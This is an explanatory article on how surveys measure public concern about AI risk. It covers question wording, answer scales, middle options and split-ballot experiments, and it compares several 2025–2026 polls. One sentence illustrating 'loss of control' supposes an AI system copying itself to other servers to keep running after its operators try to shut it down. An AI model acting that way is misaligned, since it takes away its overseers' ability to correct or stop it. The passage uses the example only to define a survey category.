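# Surveys of Public Concern about AI Risk: General Questions, Named Harms and the Effect of Wording

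## What does a survey question about AI risk measure?

Surveys of public concern about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask people how much harm they expect from it. Polling firms, universities, governments and advocacy groups run them. In these surveys, "risk" can mean lost jobs, fake videos, a bioweapon designed with a chatbot's help, machines that nobody can switch off, or human extinction. Some questions name one of these harms, while others mention only the risks of AI as a whole, so respondents must decide which harms to consider.

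An item is one survey question with its answer options. A general-risk item is about the risks or harms of AI as a whole, and a named-harm item is about one stated harm. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), a survey of 5,023 US adults, included both. In the general-risk item, respondents rated "the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) for society as a whole", and 57% chose "high" or "very high". In the named-harm item, 51% were extremely or very concerned about people getting worse at doing things on their own because they use AI.

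The two questions use different scales, so the slightly lower figure for this one harm doesn't show that it worries people less than AI in general. "High" is a judgment about the size of a danger, while "very concerned" describes a feeling, and the middle options don't correspond either. Counting the "somewhat concerned" as worried raises the figure for the named harm to 82%, far above the 57% who rated the general risk "high". Counting "medium" risk as well raises the general figure to 83%, which makes the two nearly identical. The data don't show which cutoff is right.

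### From question to answer

*Survey Questionnaire Construction*, a US Census Bureau guide (Martin, 2006), describes four steps in answering a question: understanding it, recalling relevant material, forming a judgment and fitting that judgment to the options offered. The scheme comes from cognitive psychology. Effortmark's *Book review* of *The Psychology of Survey Response*, by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, lists smaller operations within each step, such as linking key terms to concepts and filling in details that memory lacks. Martin cautions that little research shows people actually follow this sequence. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) still finds the model useful but adds an account of motivation, in which people save effort by settling for a passable answer, and another that treats the survey as a conversation. Even as a rough sketch,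 the four steps show where two people who give the same answer can differ in how they reached it.

The term "AI" can itself mean different things to different respondents. Early in its survey, Pew described AI as something that learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, a description that covers both a phone's dictation feature and an autonomous weapon. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven re-ran a published poll on 500 US adults, used AI-assisted interviews to find out what they had in mind, and found that they were not all judging the same "AI". The firm has an interest in finding fault with standard polls, but this result is not surprising. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes the same problem across countries, where wording that is clear in one of the roughly 140 countries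 Gallup polls may confuse people in another.

Next the respondent recalls something to judge, perhaps a child's homework or a news story about a faked video. Earlier questions influence what comes to mind. Martin gives the example of an obscure "monetary control bill", which won more support when questions about inflation came before it, presumably because people took it for an anti-inflation measure. In Pew's published questionnaire, the item about losing abilities comes shortly before the rating of AI's risks, so respondents had just thought about that harm when they rated the risks in general. About half had also just rated the benefits, because Pew randomised which rating came first.

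A general question about AI risk gives people no rule for combining their various considerations into one answer. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites one view from political science that people average whatever considerations are salient at that moment. Someone who is sure that AI will make children lazier and someone who sees a small chance of catastrophe can both answer "high". People also have to decide whether benefits count against risks. Pew Research Center avoided this in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) by asking about each separately, and 15% rated both as high. Those people would probably land in the middle of the seven-point scale in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which runs from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", alongside people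 who see little benefit or risk.

The last step, in which respondents fit their judgment to the answer options, can change a headline figure by tens of points. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents see AI as risky for society, counting everyone who chose "somewhat", "mostly" or "very". That looks far more alarming than Pew's 57%, which excludes people who chose "medium", but it is close to the 83% Pew gets when they are included.

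Offering a middle option can also change the results. Dreksler and colleagues report a British survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks and 43% saw the two as equal. They also report an October 2023 survey in which 48% of UK adults saw more risks and 38% saw more benefits, but they give no "equal" share for it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Without the middle option, that 37% would have had to pick a side or skip the question.

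Some people have no view on the question they are asked. In Pew's 2025 rating of risks, 11% of respondents chose "not sure". Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes long interviews, that the figure reaches the high teens or low twenties on some AI questions. If a survey doesn't offer that option, many of these people will answer anyway, because being asked implies that they should be able to. Dreksler and colleagues mention that the polling firm Ipsos regularly adds a made-up politician to its polls as a check. In 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least "a fair amount" about this person.

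### Six details

For any harm, an item can fix or leave open six details: who or what causes it, what kind of harm it is, who suffers, how bad it is, when it happens and how likely it is. Pew's two items from 2025 compare like this:

| Detail | General-risk item | Named-harm item |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "AI", nothing more | People's own use of AI |
| Kind of harm | Open | Less ability to do things unaided |
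| Who suffers | "Society as a whole" | People in general |
| How bad | Open | Open ("worse") |
| When | Open | Open ("will") |
| How likely | Open | Open |

Naming the harm settles less than one might expect. Half the details are still up to the respondent.

The cause of the harm matters most for anyone who wants to act on the answer. Misuse is harm that people do with AI as a tool, as when a swindler clones a grandson's voice and phones his grandmother for money. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human wishes and that nobody can correct, as when a system copies itself to other servers to keep running after its operators try to shut it down. Everyday social harms can occur without either, as when a pupil lets a chatbot write every essay and never learns to write. Some phrases can cover more than one of these groups. "False information from AI" could mean deliberate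 propaganda, which is misuse, or a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

Answers depend a good deal on whether a question asks about harm to people in general or to the respondent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the University of Pennsylvania, 58% of US adults expected AI to have a negative impact on employment and jobs. A few months earlier, in a panel of mostly the same people, 29% worried that they could lose their own job or some of their hours. Part of the gap is due to the 30% of the sample who were not working.

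Few survey questions specify how severe a harm they mean. The questionnaire for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey of Americans, in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, defines a "global risk" as something that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's people. A time frame is easier to state, and Annenberg used ten years.

Likelihood causes the most confusion. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people who say they are concerned may be considering how probable a harm is, or only how terrible it would be. These judgements can differ considerably. In an October 2023 survey of 400 US registered voters described in their review, extinction and the collapse of civilisation ranked among the harms with the greatest impact, while the harms voters thought most likely included information warfare and loss of privacy. A question about whether extinction is likely,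 such as the one in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), therefore does not measure fear of extinction.

### Answer formats

Pew and Annenberg mostly use rating scales, which are ordered options such as "very low" to "very high". In an agree-disagree item, respondents instead say whether they agree with a statement. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) whether they agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities"; 69% agreed and 19% disagreed.

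The weakness of the format is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Martin suggests that it arises because such items present only one side, and notes that it is stronger among less educated respondents. It probably explains some of a 50-point gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Acquiescence inflates support for whichever view the statement expresses. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) used a statement in AI's favour, and 35% agreed while 37% disagreed. If the statement had been that the risks outweigh the benefits, the worried share would probably have been larger.

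Forced-choice questions make respondents pick one of several stated options, which removes the pull towards "agree". But when the options include arguments, those arguments can influence the answers. Martin describes experiments with a question about a law that would make people turn down their heating in a fuel shortage. Adding "or do you oppose such a law" did not change the answers, but adding a reason to oppose it, that it would be too hard to enforce, moved them towards opposition. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) raises a similar problem with an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, in which one option paired help for American workers with a stated cost. ITIF is a think tank with its own position on technology policy, and its use of the word "propaganda" is polemical. Its objection to the options is still sound, because the result depends partly on which arguments the pollster included.

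Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, so they can reveal answers the pollster did not foresee. Martin describes an experiment that asked people about the most important problem facing the United States, just as a cold spell was raising fears of an energy shortage. One in five people who answered in their own words named food and energy shortages. Only one person did so among those given a list of problems, which had been drawn up earlier and did not include shortages. Open-ended answers are often vague, though, and researchers have to sort them into categories. In 2025, Pew combined the two formats by asking people who rated the risks of AI as high to give their main reason in their own words.

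### Who answers

A probability sample recruits people at random from the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel takes whoever signs up, and the pollster then adjusts the results to match the population on traits such as age and education. Only random selection justifies the usual margin of error, which for a share $p$ among $n$ people is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

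at 95% confidence. With 1,000 people and a share of 50% it comes to 3.1 percentage points. Adjustment widens it: Annenberg's 1,320 respondents would give 2.7 points by the formula, and Annenberg reports 3.5. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It is no guide to how many people would have answered differently had the wording been different.

Opt-in panels also attract careless or dishonest respondents. Dreksler and colleagues cite Pew Research Center's finding that 4% to 7% of people from such sources give bogus answers, which tend to be positive. These answers hardly affect estimates of a common belief, but they could outnumber the real ones for a rare belief. Pew also warns of a newer danger, that bad actors use AI to fake survey responses at scale. The distinction between opt-in and random samples isn't always clear, since Verasight recruits partly by random mailing and text message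 and partly by online targeting.

### Three kinds of evidence about wording

Comparing different polls is the weakest way to learn how wording affects answers, because the polls also differ in date, sample and mode (online or by telephone, for instance). The date alone can make a large difference. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans the same question twice, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. If the two polls had been worded differently, a reader could have mistaken that rise for an effect of wording.

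Comparing items within one poll is better than comparing across polls, because the people, the date and the mode stay the same. Annenberg's June–July 2026 survey also kept the same answer scale, and found that 39% expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative, while 69% expected a negative impact on personal privacy and data security. Such a comparison would be much weaker in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), because respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about losing control to AI but rated its overall effect from positive to negative.

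Annenberg's figures of 39% and 69% do not contradict each other, because a person can expect AI to worsen privacy and improve medicine and still judge its overall effect as neutral. The order of questions can also affect answers. Martin reports that people who have just rated their marriage sometimes leave it out when they rate their life as a whole. Similarly, someone who has just answered a question about jobs might leave jobs out of a general rating of AI.

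The strongest evidence that wording affects answers comes from split-ballot experiments. Researchers divide one sample at random and give each group a different version of a question, so the groups differ only by chance and by the wording. In the classic example, half the respondents are asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and half whether it should "forbid" them. Support for free speech is more than 20 percentage points higher when the question uses "forbid". Donald Rugg found the effect in 1941, and others have since replicated it in English and German.

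Pollsters can already test the effect of wording with split ballots. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) includes a marker that randomly assigns each panelist to one of two forms. Pew's June 2025 survey had about 2,500 people on each form, enough that a gap of much more than three points would rarely arise by chance. Pew used the forms in that survey mainly to fit in more questions, asking each half different ones. A split ballot can show that wording changes answers, but not which wording comes closer to what people think. Neither the "forbid" nor the "allow" version of a question gives the true level of support for free speech, and the same limit applies to questions about AI risk.

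### The state of the field

Experiments of this kind are scarce in research on AI opinion. Dreksler and colleagues draw on a database of 1,872 items from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Among the surveys with a recorded sampling method, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. Only 11% of the questions offered a "don't know" option. The reviewers call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks a shared theory and well-tested standard measures. They knew of no study that had systematically tested whether the various general questions about AI produce different answers.

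*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a newer review, points to the same conclusion. It covered 251 studies, 39% of them about AI in general. Nearly 60% of all the studies used ordinary surveys and 12% used survey experiments, which include experiments that vary a scenario or news text but keep the question the same.

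## What do people mean when they say the risks of AI are high?

There is no experiment on the general questions, so the best evidence on how far their results agree is a comparison of separate polls. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the research website Our World in Data, compares five US surveys with probability samples. In all five, more people gave a negative answer about AI than a positive one.

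The figures below are percentages of US adults in 2026 surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup (2026) with Bentley University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Quinnipiac University and the polling firm Ipsos. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the Ipsos results.

| Survey | Question | Negative | Positive | Middle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
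| Pew Research Center, June | Does more AI in daily life make you feel more concerned or more excited? | 52 | 9 | 37 | 43 |
| Gallup, May | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39 | 9 | 52 | 30 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Will AI's impact on the US over ten years be negative or positive? | 39 | 18 | 35 | 21 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Will AI do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives? | 55 | 34 | Not offered | 21 |
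| ABC News (Ipsos), October | Is AI a bad or a good thing for society? | 57 | 42 | Not offered | 15 |

Three of these polls found a negative majority and two did not. The positive share varies more than the negative share, from 9% to 42%, and much of that variation depends on whether the poll offered a middle option. When it was offered, 35% to 52% of people chose it, and it seems to draw away a larger share of the positive side than of the negative side. Among people who picked a side, 85% were negative in Pew's poll, 81% in Gallup's and 68% in Annenberg's, compared with 62% and 58% in the two polls without a middle option.

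Strong views in the Ipsos poll were also mostly negative, with 17% calling AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% calling it "extremely good". Another 40% gave a milder negative answer and 40% a milder positive one, so the whole negative lead comes from people with strong views.

### Where the middle group would go

Pew's poll and Quinnipiac's look as if they might differ only in their options. Suppose that both measured a single attitude, and that Quinnipiac simply made Pew's middle group choose. Of the 37 points in the middle, let $g$ go to "more good", $h$ to "more harm" and $n$ to no opinion. Then

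$$9+g=34,\qquad 52+h=55,\qquad g+h+n=37$$

which gives $g=25$, $h=3$ and $n=9$. The middle group would have to favour AI by about eight to one, although the people who did pick a side in Pew's poll were concerned rather than excited by nearly six to one.

That isn't impossible, because "excited" is a strong word, and people who find AI mildly useful may have chosen "equally concerned and excited" when Pew offered nothing milder. But the same calculation gives different results for other polls. To turn Gallup's result into Quinnipiac's, 25 points would have to move from Gallup's middle group to good, 16 to harm and 11 to no opinion. To turn Annenberg's into the Ipsos result, 24 points would have to move from "equal" or "not sure" to good and 18 to bad. So people in the middle would lean towards AI by eight to one, three to two or four to three, depending on which polls one compares.

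Comparing Pew with Annenberg gives more evidence against the idea of a single attitude. Both polls were in the field in late June 2026 and both offered a middle option, but 52% of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, while 39% of Annenberg's expected it to have a negative impact on the country. Counting everyone who told Annenberg they weren't sure as negative would raise that figure only to 47%. Unless the two samples differ a good deal, some people must be more concerned than excited about AI without expecting it to be bad for the country, just as someone waiting for an operation can be far more worried than excited and still expect it to do them good.

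The Pew and Quinnipiac polls also differ in date and method, which makes the comparison less certain. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults in March, while Pew surveyed 3,488 in June, mostly online. People may give more positive answers to a live interviewer than on a web form, which would raise Quinnipiac's positive share. Opinion could also have changed between the polls. The share expecting more harm than good had risen 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and at that pace it would have reached about 58% by June.

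The surveys also show different trends over time. Quinnipiac's negative share rose by 11 points in just under a year, while Gallup's rose by eight, from 31% in May 2025 to 39% in May 2026, and Pew's rose by two. Gallup's figure had earlier fallen from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, when Gallup also reported that the share who saw equal harm and good had risen from 50% to 57%. Anyone who followed only Gallup in 2025 would have thought that Americans were becoming less worried about AI, but Pew's figure stayed between 50% and 52% throughout.

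People have fairly steady views on each question, even though their answers to one question can't stand in for their answers to another. Annenberg asked mostly the same people its question twice, about four months apart, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

### Concern since 2021

Pew's question has the longest record of the five. The figures are again percentages of US adults.

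| Survey date | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming widely known. Survey answers have barely changed since then, even though AI has improved greatly.

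The first row comes from a slightly different question. In 2021, Pew opened with a short definition of AI and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later surveys ask about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the six results as one trend, probably fairly. Concern rose by one point when the wording changed, then by 14 points in the next survey, which kept the new wording. The change could have hidden a real shift in 2022, but the two versions differ less than they seem to, because the questionnaire in Pew Research Center (2025) still gives nearly the same definition in the question just before this one.

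Roser notes that concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one at the start of the series, in 2021, and by more than five to one at the end, in 2026. Both ratios are correct, but the excited group is small, so small changes in its size change the ratio a lot. If concern had stayed at 37% while excitement fell from 18% to 9%, the ratio would still have doubled.

### Reasons behind a high rating

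In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 people, a random half of the 57% who had rated AI's risks as high, to give their main reason in their own words, because the rating alone didn't show what worried them. Coders sorted the replies into categories and could put one reply into several.

In the same summer, the polling firm Civiqs asked its online panel, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). Its coders assigned each person one category, based on the concern they expressed most strongly. The table combines some of Civiqs' smaller categories to match Pew's.

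| Reason | Pew: % of those who rated the risks high | Pew: % of all adults | Civiqs: % of those who named a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost abilities, dependence, weaker human connections | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| False information, including deepfakes | 18 | 10 | 29 |
| Control of AI | 17 | 10 | 20 |
| Use by criminals and other bad actors | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Job loss | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Safety, privacy and data security | 5 | 3 | 7 |

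The third column converts Pew's figures to shares of all adults by multiplying them by 0.57, the share who rated the risks high. For control, 0.57 × 17% is 9.7%, or about one adult in ten. Civiqs's figures can't be converted this way because Civiqs left out people who said AI wasn't unsafe or who seemed unsure, and didn't report how many there were.

The shares of all adults are low because Pew didn't ask for reasons from the 26% who rated the risks as medium, and 16% of the people it did ask left the answer blank. Some of those who rated the risks as medium surely have the same worries in a milder form. Among those who wrote an answer, 32% mentioned lost abilities and 20% mentioned control. The sampling error is about two points either way, so false information and control are effectively tied for second place.

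Only about 5% of adults gave job loss as a reason for rating the risks of AI high, although 56% had told Quinnipiac two months earlier that AI would reduce job opportunities. The two results are compatible, because an open-ended question measures salience, or how readily something comes to mind. A person who writes one line about schoolchildren becoming lazy may be just as sure that AI will eliminate jobs. The 5% are the people for whom job loss came to mind first or nearly first, so the figure doesn't show how many people worry about it.

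Lost abilities are the most common reason Pew's respondents gave for rating the risks high, but they come only fourth on Civiqs's list. Question order may be one reason for the difference, because Pew had asked everyone about this harm shortly beforehand. The word "unsafe" may also have made Civiqs's respondents less likely to name it. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice is plainly unsafe, but few people would call it a safety problem when one writes a pupil's essay, even though that is bad for the pupil. The published figures can't separate these two explanations, but a split ballot that left out Pew's earlier question for half the sample could.

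The two surveys differ much less on control (17% and 20%) and job loss (9% in both). This is some evidence that these figures don't depend heavily on wording.

It is less clear what people mean by "control". Pew's 17% may cover more than fear of losing control to AI systems themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* prints an example reply from a man in his sixties who thinks society will be "too slow to regulate and control AI". Pew's detailed results split the category into "AI taking over", at 9%, and "no control over AI", at 8%. Even the first label is ambiguous, since a teacher whose reply Pew prints under lost abilities described curiosity and problem-solving as human traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us".

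Civiqs separated these concerns more clearly. Its 20% consists of 12% who complained about a lack of control and regulation, often mentioning companies chasing profit, and 8% who feared that AI would become autonomous, which Civiqs labels the "Terminator scenario". In Pew's survey, "AI taking over" works out at about 5% of all adults. So only a small minority explain a high rating, unprompted, by saying that AI could escape human control. Far more express concern when a pollster raises the subject. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

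Misuse is just as hard to count. Pew puts the use of AI for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking, at 11%. It classes deepfakes as false information, along with the difficulty of telling what is real (11%) and the spread of misinformation (6%). But people usually make deepfakes on purpose, so deepfakes could also count as misuse. If all of these replies counted as misuse, the total could reach 28% of the people who rated the risks high, or somewhat less if coders put some replies in more than one category. Recoding the same replies this way would make misuse the most common reason, ahead of lost abilities.

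Answers that blame people rather than AI are even harder to classify. One person in the Civiqs survey wrote, under job loss, that AI wasn't frightening but "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". The coders counted this as a worry about AI, and it would also count as one on a general-risk item, though this person might care more about labour law than about changes to the technology.

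People also don't keep risks and benefits as separate as Pew's two ratings suggest. Pew asked 421 people why they had rated the benefits of AI as low. Some said AI isn't very useful, but 32% talked about lost abilities and connections, 7% about job loss and 7% about criminals and other bad uses. These are harms, which don't explain why the benefits would be small. For at least some people, both ratings seem to express one overall opinion of AI.

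That can't be true of the 15% of adults in Pew Research Center's survey who rated both the risks and the benefits as high. They make up about a quarter of the people who saw high risks, and well over half of those who saw high benefits. More educated people are more likely to give each of these ratings. Among adults with a postgraduate degree, 61% rated the risks high and 33% rated the benefits high, compared with 51% and 20% of those with a high school education or less. Both people who dislike AI and people who think it is very important can rate its risks as high.

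### Oneself or society

Two 2025 polls of Americans seemed to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% thought the opposite. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew's middle option can't explain the difference, because making the people who chose it pick a side could only raise the concerned share further above Ipsos's 41%.

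Second Raven tried to explain this contrast with follow-up interviews. In October 2025 the firm asked 500 US adults about the Ipsos statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing when they answered. Most had judged AI by its effects on individuals, such as whether it saves time or helps to find information. In this group 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, and 31% of them agreed while 39% disagreed.

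The numbers are consistent with one another. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

$$0.64\times 62+0.36\times 31\approx 51,\qquad 0.64\times 10+0.36\times 39\approx 20$$

which is close to the overall result. But they don't explain the Ipsos poll. Even if all 500 people had considered society, and had answered like the 36% who did, only 39% would have disagreed with the statement. Ipsos found 41% on that side without any such prompting. Second Raven calls its own overall result familiar, yet it found about half as many people who disagreed as Ipsos had.

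Second Raven also says that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers, but its method can't establish that. The firm interviewed people after they had answered, so they may have looked for reasons that fitted what they had just said. People who already dislike AI are also probably quicker to bring up unemployment and surveillance. The firm sorted the interviews itself, and it has its own method to promote. Its finding is suggestive, but someone outside the firm needs to check it.

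The October 2026 Ipsos poll that ABC News reported offers a partial check, because it asked the same people about society and about themselves. For society, 57% called AI bad and 42% good. For themselves personally, 49% called it bad and 50% good. The difference between personal and social effects is therefore real and appears in a large probability sample, but it is much smaller than Second Raven's. The balance of opinion shifts by 16 points, from 15 points negative for society to one point positive for oneself, compared with a 60-point difference between Second Raven's two groups. The questions aren't identical, but much of the larger gap probably reflects who was in each group and would have existed whichever effects they had in mind.

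The personal question also shows that the phrase "no matter how you ask" in the title of Roser's article is too strong. More Americans are negative than positive on all five questions in the comparison, but they split evenly on the personal question, which comes from one of the same five surveys.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 about AI's risks and benefits separately. Of those surveyed, 49% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, 35% for the average American, and 24% for themselves. Expected benefits hardly differed, with 26% expecting AI to be mostly or very beneficial for society and 25% for themselves. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, this suggests that people view AI more favorably in their own lives because they see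 less risk there, and not because they expect to benefit more than others.

Personal experience with AI also seems to matter. Annenberg divided its sample by how often people had used AI in the past month. Among those who hadn't used it, 54% expected a negative impact on the United States and 9% a positive one. Among frequent users, 29% expected a negative impact and 29% a positive one. Most likely, using AI makes people like it more, and people who like it use it more.

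### Expecting harm and benefit together

Many people who expect harm from AI expect good from it too. Eom and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements about using AI in science and technology. About 70% agreed at least somewhat that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% that it would have valuable unintended outcomes. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 21% of the sample must have agreed with both statements, and as many as 52% could have.

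These were agree-disagree items, so acquiescence probably raised both figures. It can't easily explain the difference between them, since it should have raised both about equally. The gap is even sharper in strong agreement, with one person in five strongly agreeing about the harmful outcomes and only 6% about the valuable ones. Few people disagreed with either statement (11% for harmful surprises and 17% for valuable ones), and most of the rest chose the neutral option.

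More people agreed that AI would make life better for the average person (45%) than agreed that it would make life worse (35%). The phrase "in science and technology" may help to explain this, because it could bring to mind medical research, the only one of 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. But the same phrase preceded the statements about unintended outcomes, where harm drew much more agreement than benefit. The same sample therefore expected AI to cause unintended harm but was still more inclined to think that it would leave the average person better off.

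## Which harms worry people when each is named?

Far more people say they worry about a harm when a survey names it than bring it up on their own. In a Pew Research Center survey, about 5% of US adults gave job loss as a reason for rating AI's risks high. When Anthropic (2026) put job loss on a list of possible harms, 64% of Americans said it worried them.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents flagged which of 20 harms concerned them personally, then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who answered "somewhat worried" or above, which covers four of the five points.

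Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) covers a smaller survey of 1,519 US adults from September 2025. The question was "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?", and people could answer "extremely", "very", "somewhat" or "not at all" concerned, or say that they were unfamiliar with the topic. The table shows the percentage who were at least somewhat worried or concerned. The technology news site The Decoder read the figure for rogue AI from Anthropic's chart and reported it in *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

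| Harm | Survey | At least somewhat worried or concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation in AI output | Verasight | 86 |
| AI taking jobs from humans | Verasight | 82 |
| Bias in AI training and output | Verasight | 81 |
| Humans developing relationships with AI | Verasight | 67 |
| Job loss | Anthropic | 64 |
| Cognitive dependency (people unable to think for themselves) | Anthropic | 56 |
| Misinformation | Anthropic | 52 |
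| Rogue AI | Anthropic | 27 |

Anthropic's figure for job loss is 18 points lower than Verasight's. The flagging step probably matters more than the answer scales. People who left a harm unflagged had already told Anthropic that it didn't concern them, while Verasight counted everyone as worried unless they chose "not at all" or "unfamiliar". The scales should have made Anthropic's figure higher, because it counted four answers out of five as worried and Verasight counted three out of four. Anthropic also asked about personal concern, and fewer people tend to fear for themselves than for society. Fox News found a similar difference among registered voters, 66% of whom were concerned about AI in general but fewer about it taking their own jobs.

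Misinformation leads Verasight's list but comes third on Anthropic's, 34 points lower. Verasight's phrase "in AI output" covers a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, which many users have seen. And people who think false information mostly fools others would have had little reason to flag it as a personal concern.

In Verasight's full breakdown for misinformation, 33% were extremely concerned, 26% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 9% not at all concerned, while 5% were unfamiliar with the issue. The headline figure of 86% includes the "somewhat" group and falls to 58% without it. In the same survey, 50% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, so at least 36% of the sample were concerned about misinformation without agreeing that AI made them anxious. For many of them, "somewhat concerned" is probably a fairly mild opinion.

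Anthropic has a stake in the results of its survey. It sells AI, it chose the 20 harms to list, and it presents its own policy proposals as relevant to the findings. But some findings are unflattering to AI companies. Only 15% of respondents trusted them with decisions about the technology, a lower share than for any other institution in the survey. The stated margin of error of 0.6 points is less meaningful than it would be for a random sample, because the respondents came from YouGov's online panel.

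### Worrying about job loss and expecting it

Some polls measure what people expect AI to do to employment rather than how worried they are. In a May poll of 2,058 US adults by CBS News (2026), 65% expected AI to decrease jobs, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect. Quinnipiac's 70% from March is also a prediction.

Democrats and Republicans differed more in whether they expected job losses than in whether they worried about them. In the CBS poll, 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected a decrease in jobs, a gap of 18 points. In Anthropic's survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were worried about job loss, a gap of five points. The surveys are about six months apart, so the parties may have moved further apart in the meantime. Another possible explanation is that some Republicans worry about job losses that they wouldn't predict.

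Worry doesn't seem to depend on having experienced the harm. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of the 56% who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the other 44%. These groups make up roughly 11% and 15% of the whole sample, so most people who expected significant disruption weren't worried about dependency. Anthropic calls the fear "anticipatory". People may instead be thinking of someone else, such as their children. Educators were the second most worried occupation, after people in arts and design.

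### Rating every harm or picking the worst

Anthropic used a different format for hopes, asking people to choose their top three from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. Because the formats differ, the results don't show that fear of job loss, at 64%, is more common than hope for cures, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two sets of numbers.

When everyone picks three items, the shares add up to 300% however hopeful or worried people are. With 17 items, the average share is therefore about 18%. Ratings have no such limit, and Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate of how many harms a typical respondent worried about. The top three shares add up to 172. Rogue AI, at 27%, is the lowest, and the remaining 16 harms all lie between 27% and 50%, because Anthropic reports that a majority were "not worried" about every harm outside the top three. The total must therefore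 fall between

$$172+27+16\times 27=631\qquad\text{and}\qquad 172+27+16\times 50=999$$

which means that the average person worried about somewhere between six and ten of the 20 harms. If Anthropic had asked for the top three fears, at least half of these worries would have disappeared from the results.

The question format can also reverse the ranking of harms. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 are very worried about losing their jobs and mildly worried about misinformation, while the other 40 are mildly worried about misinformation and nothing else. If they rate each harm separately, 100 report any worry about misinformation and 60 about job loss, but if they name only their biggest worry, job loss leads by 60 to 40.

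Percentages can be low when people may choose only three concerns. JL Partners polled more than 3,000 Americans between December 2025 and February 2026, and 37% put AI-powered fraud among their top three, according to *Rising Concerns Over AI Scams and Their Impact* (2026), an unsigned blog post and so a weak source. In the same poll, 24% chose robots reducing human creativity, 19% chose chatbots' effect on education and 18% chose AI showing political bias. In Verasight's survey, 81% were concerned about bias. Verasight's item wasn't limited to political bias, but most of the 63-point difference must come from the format, since Verasight's respondents could say they were "somewhat concerned" about one harm without using up a choice.

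When people can pick only three harms, the results also depend on how the pollster divides up the list. If JL Partners had listed phone scams and investment scams separately, the two could have split the vote, and neither might have come first. Ratings are less vulnerable to this, because someone who worries about both can rate both as worrying, so pollsters should use them to measure how widespread each worry is. But ratings don't make people decide what matters most, so pollsters who want to know which worry dominates should make people choose.

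### Harms missing from the list

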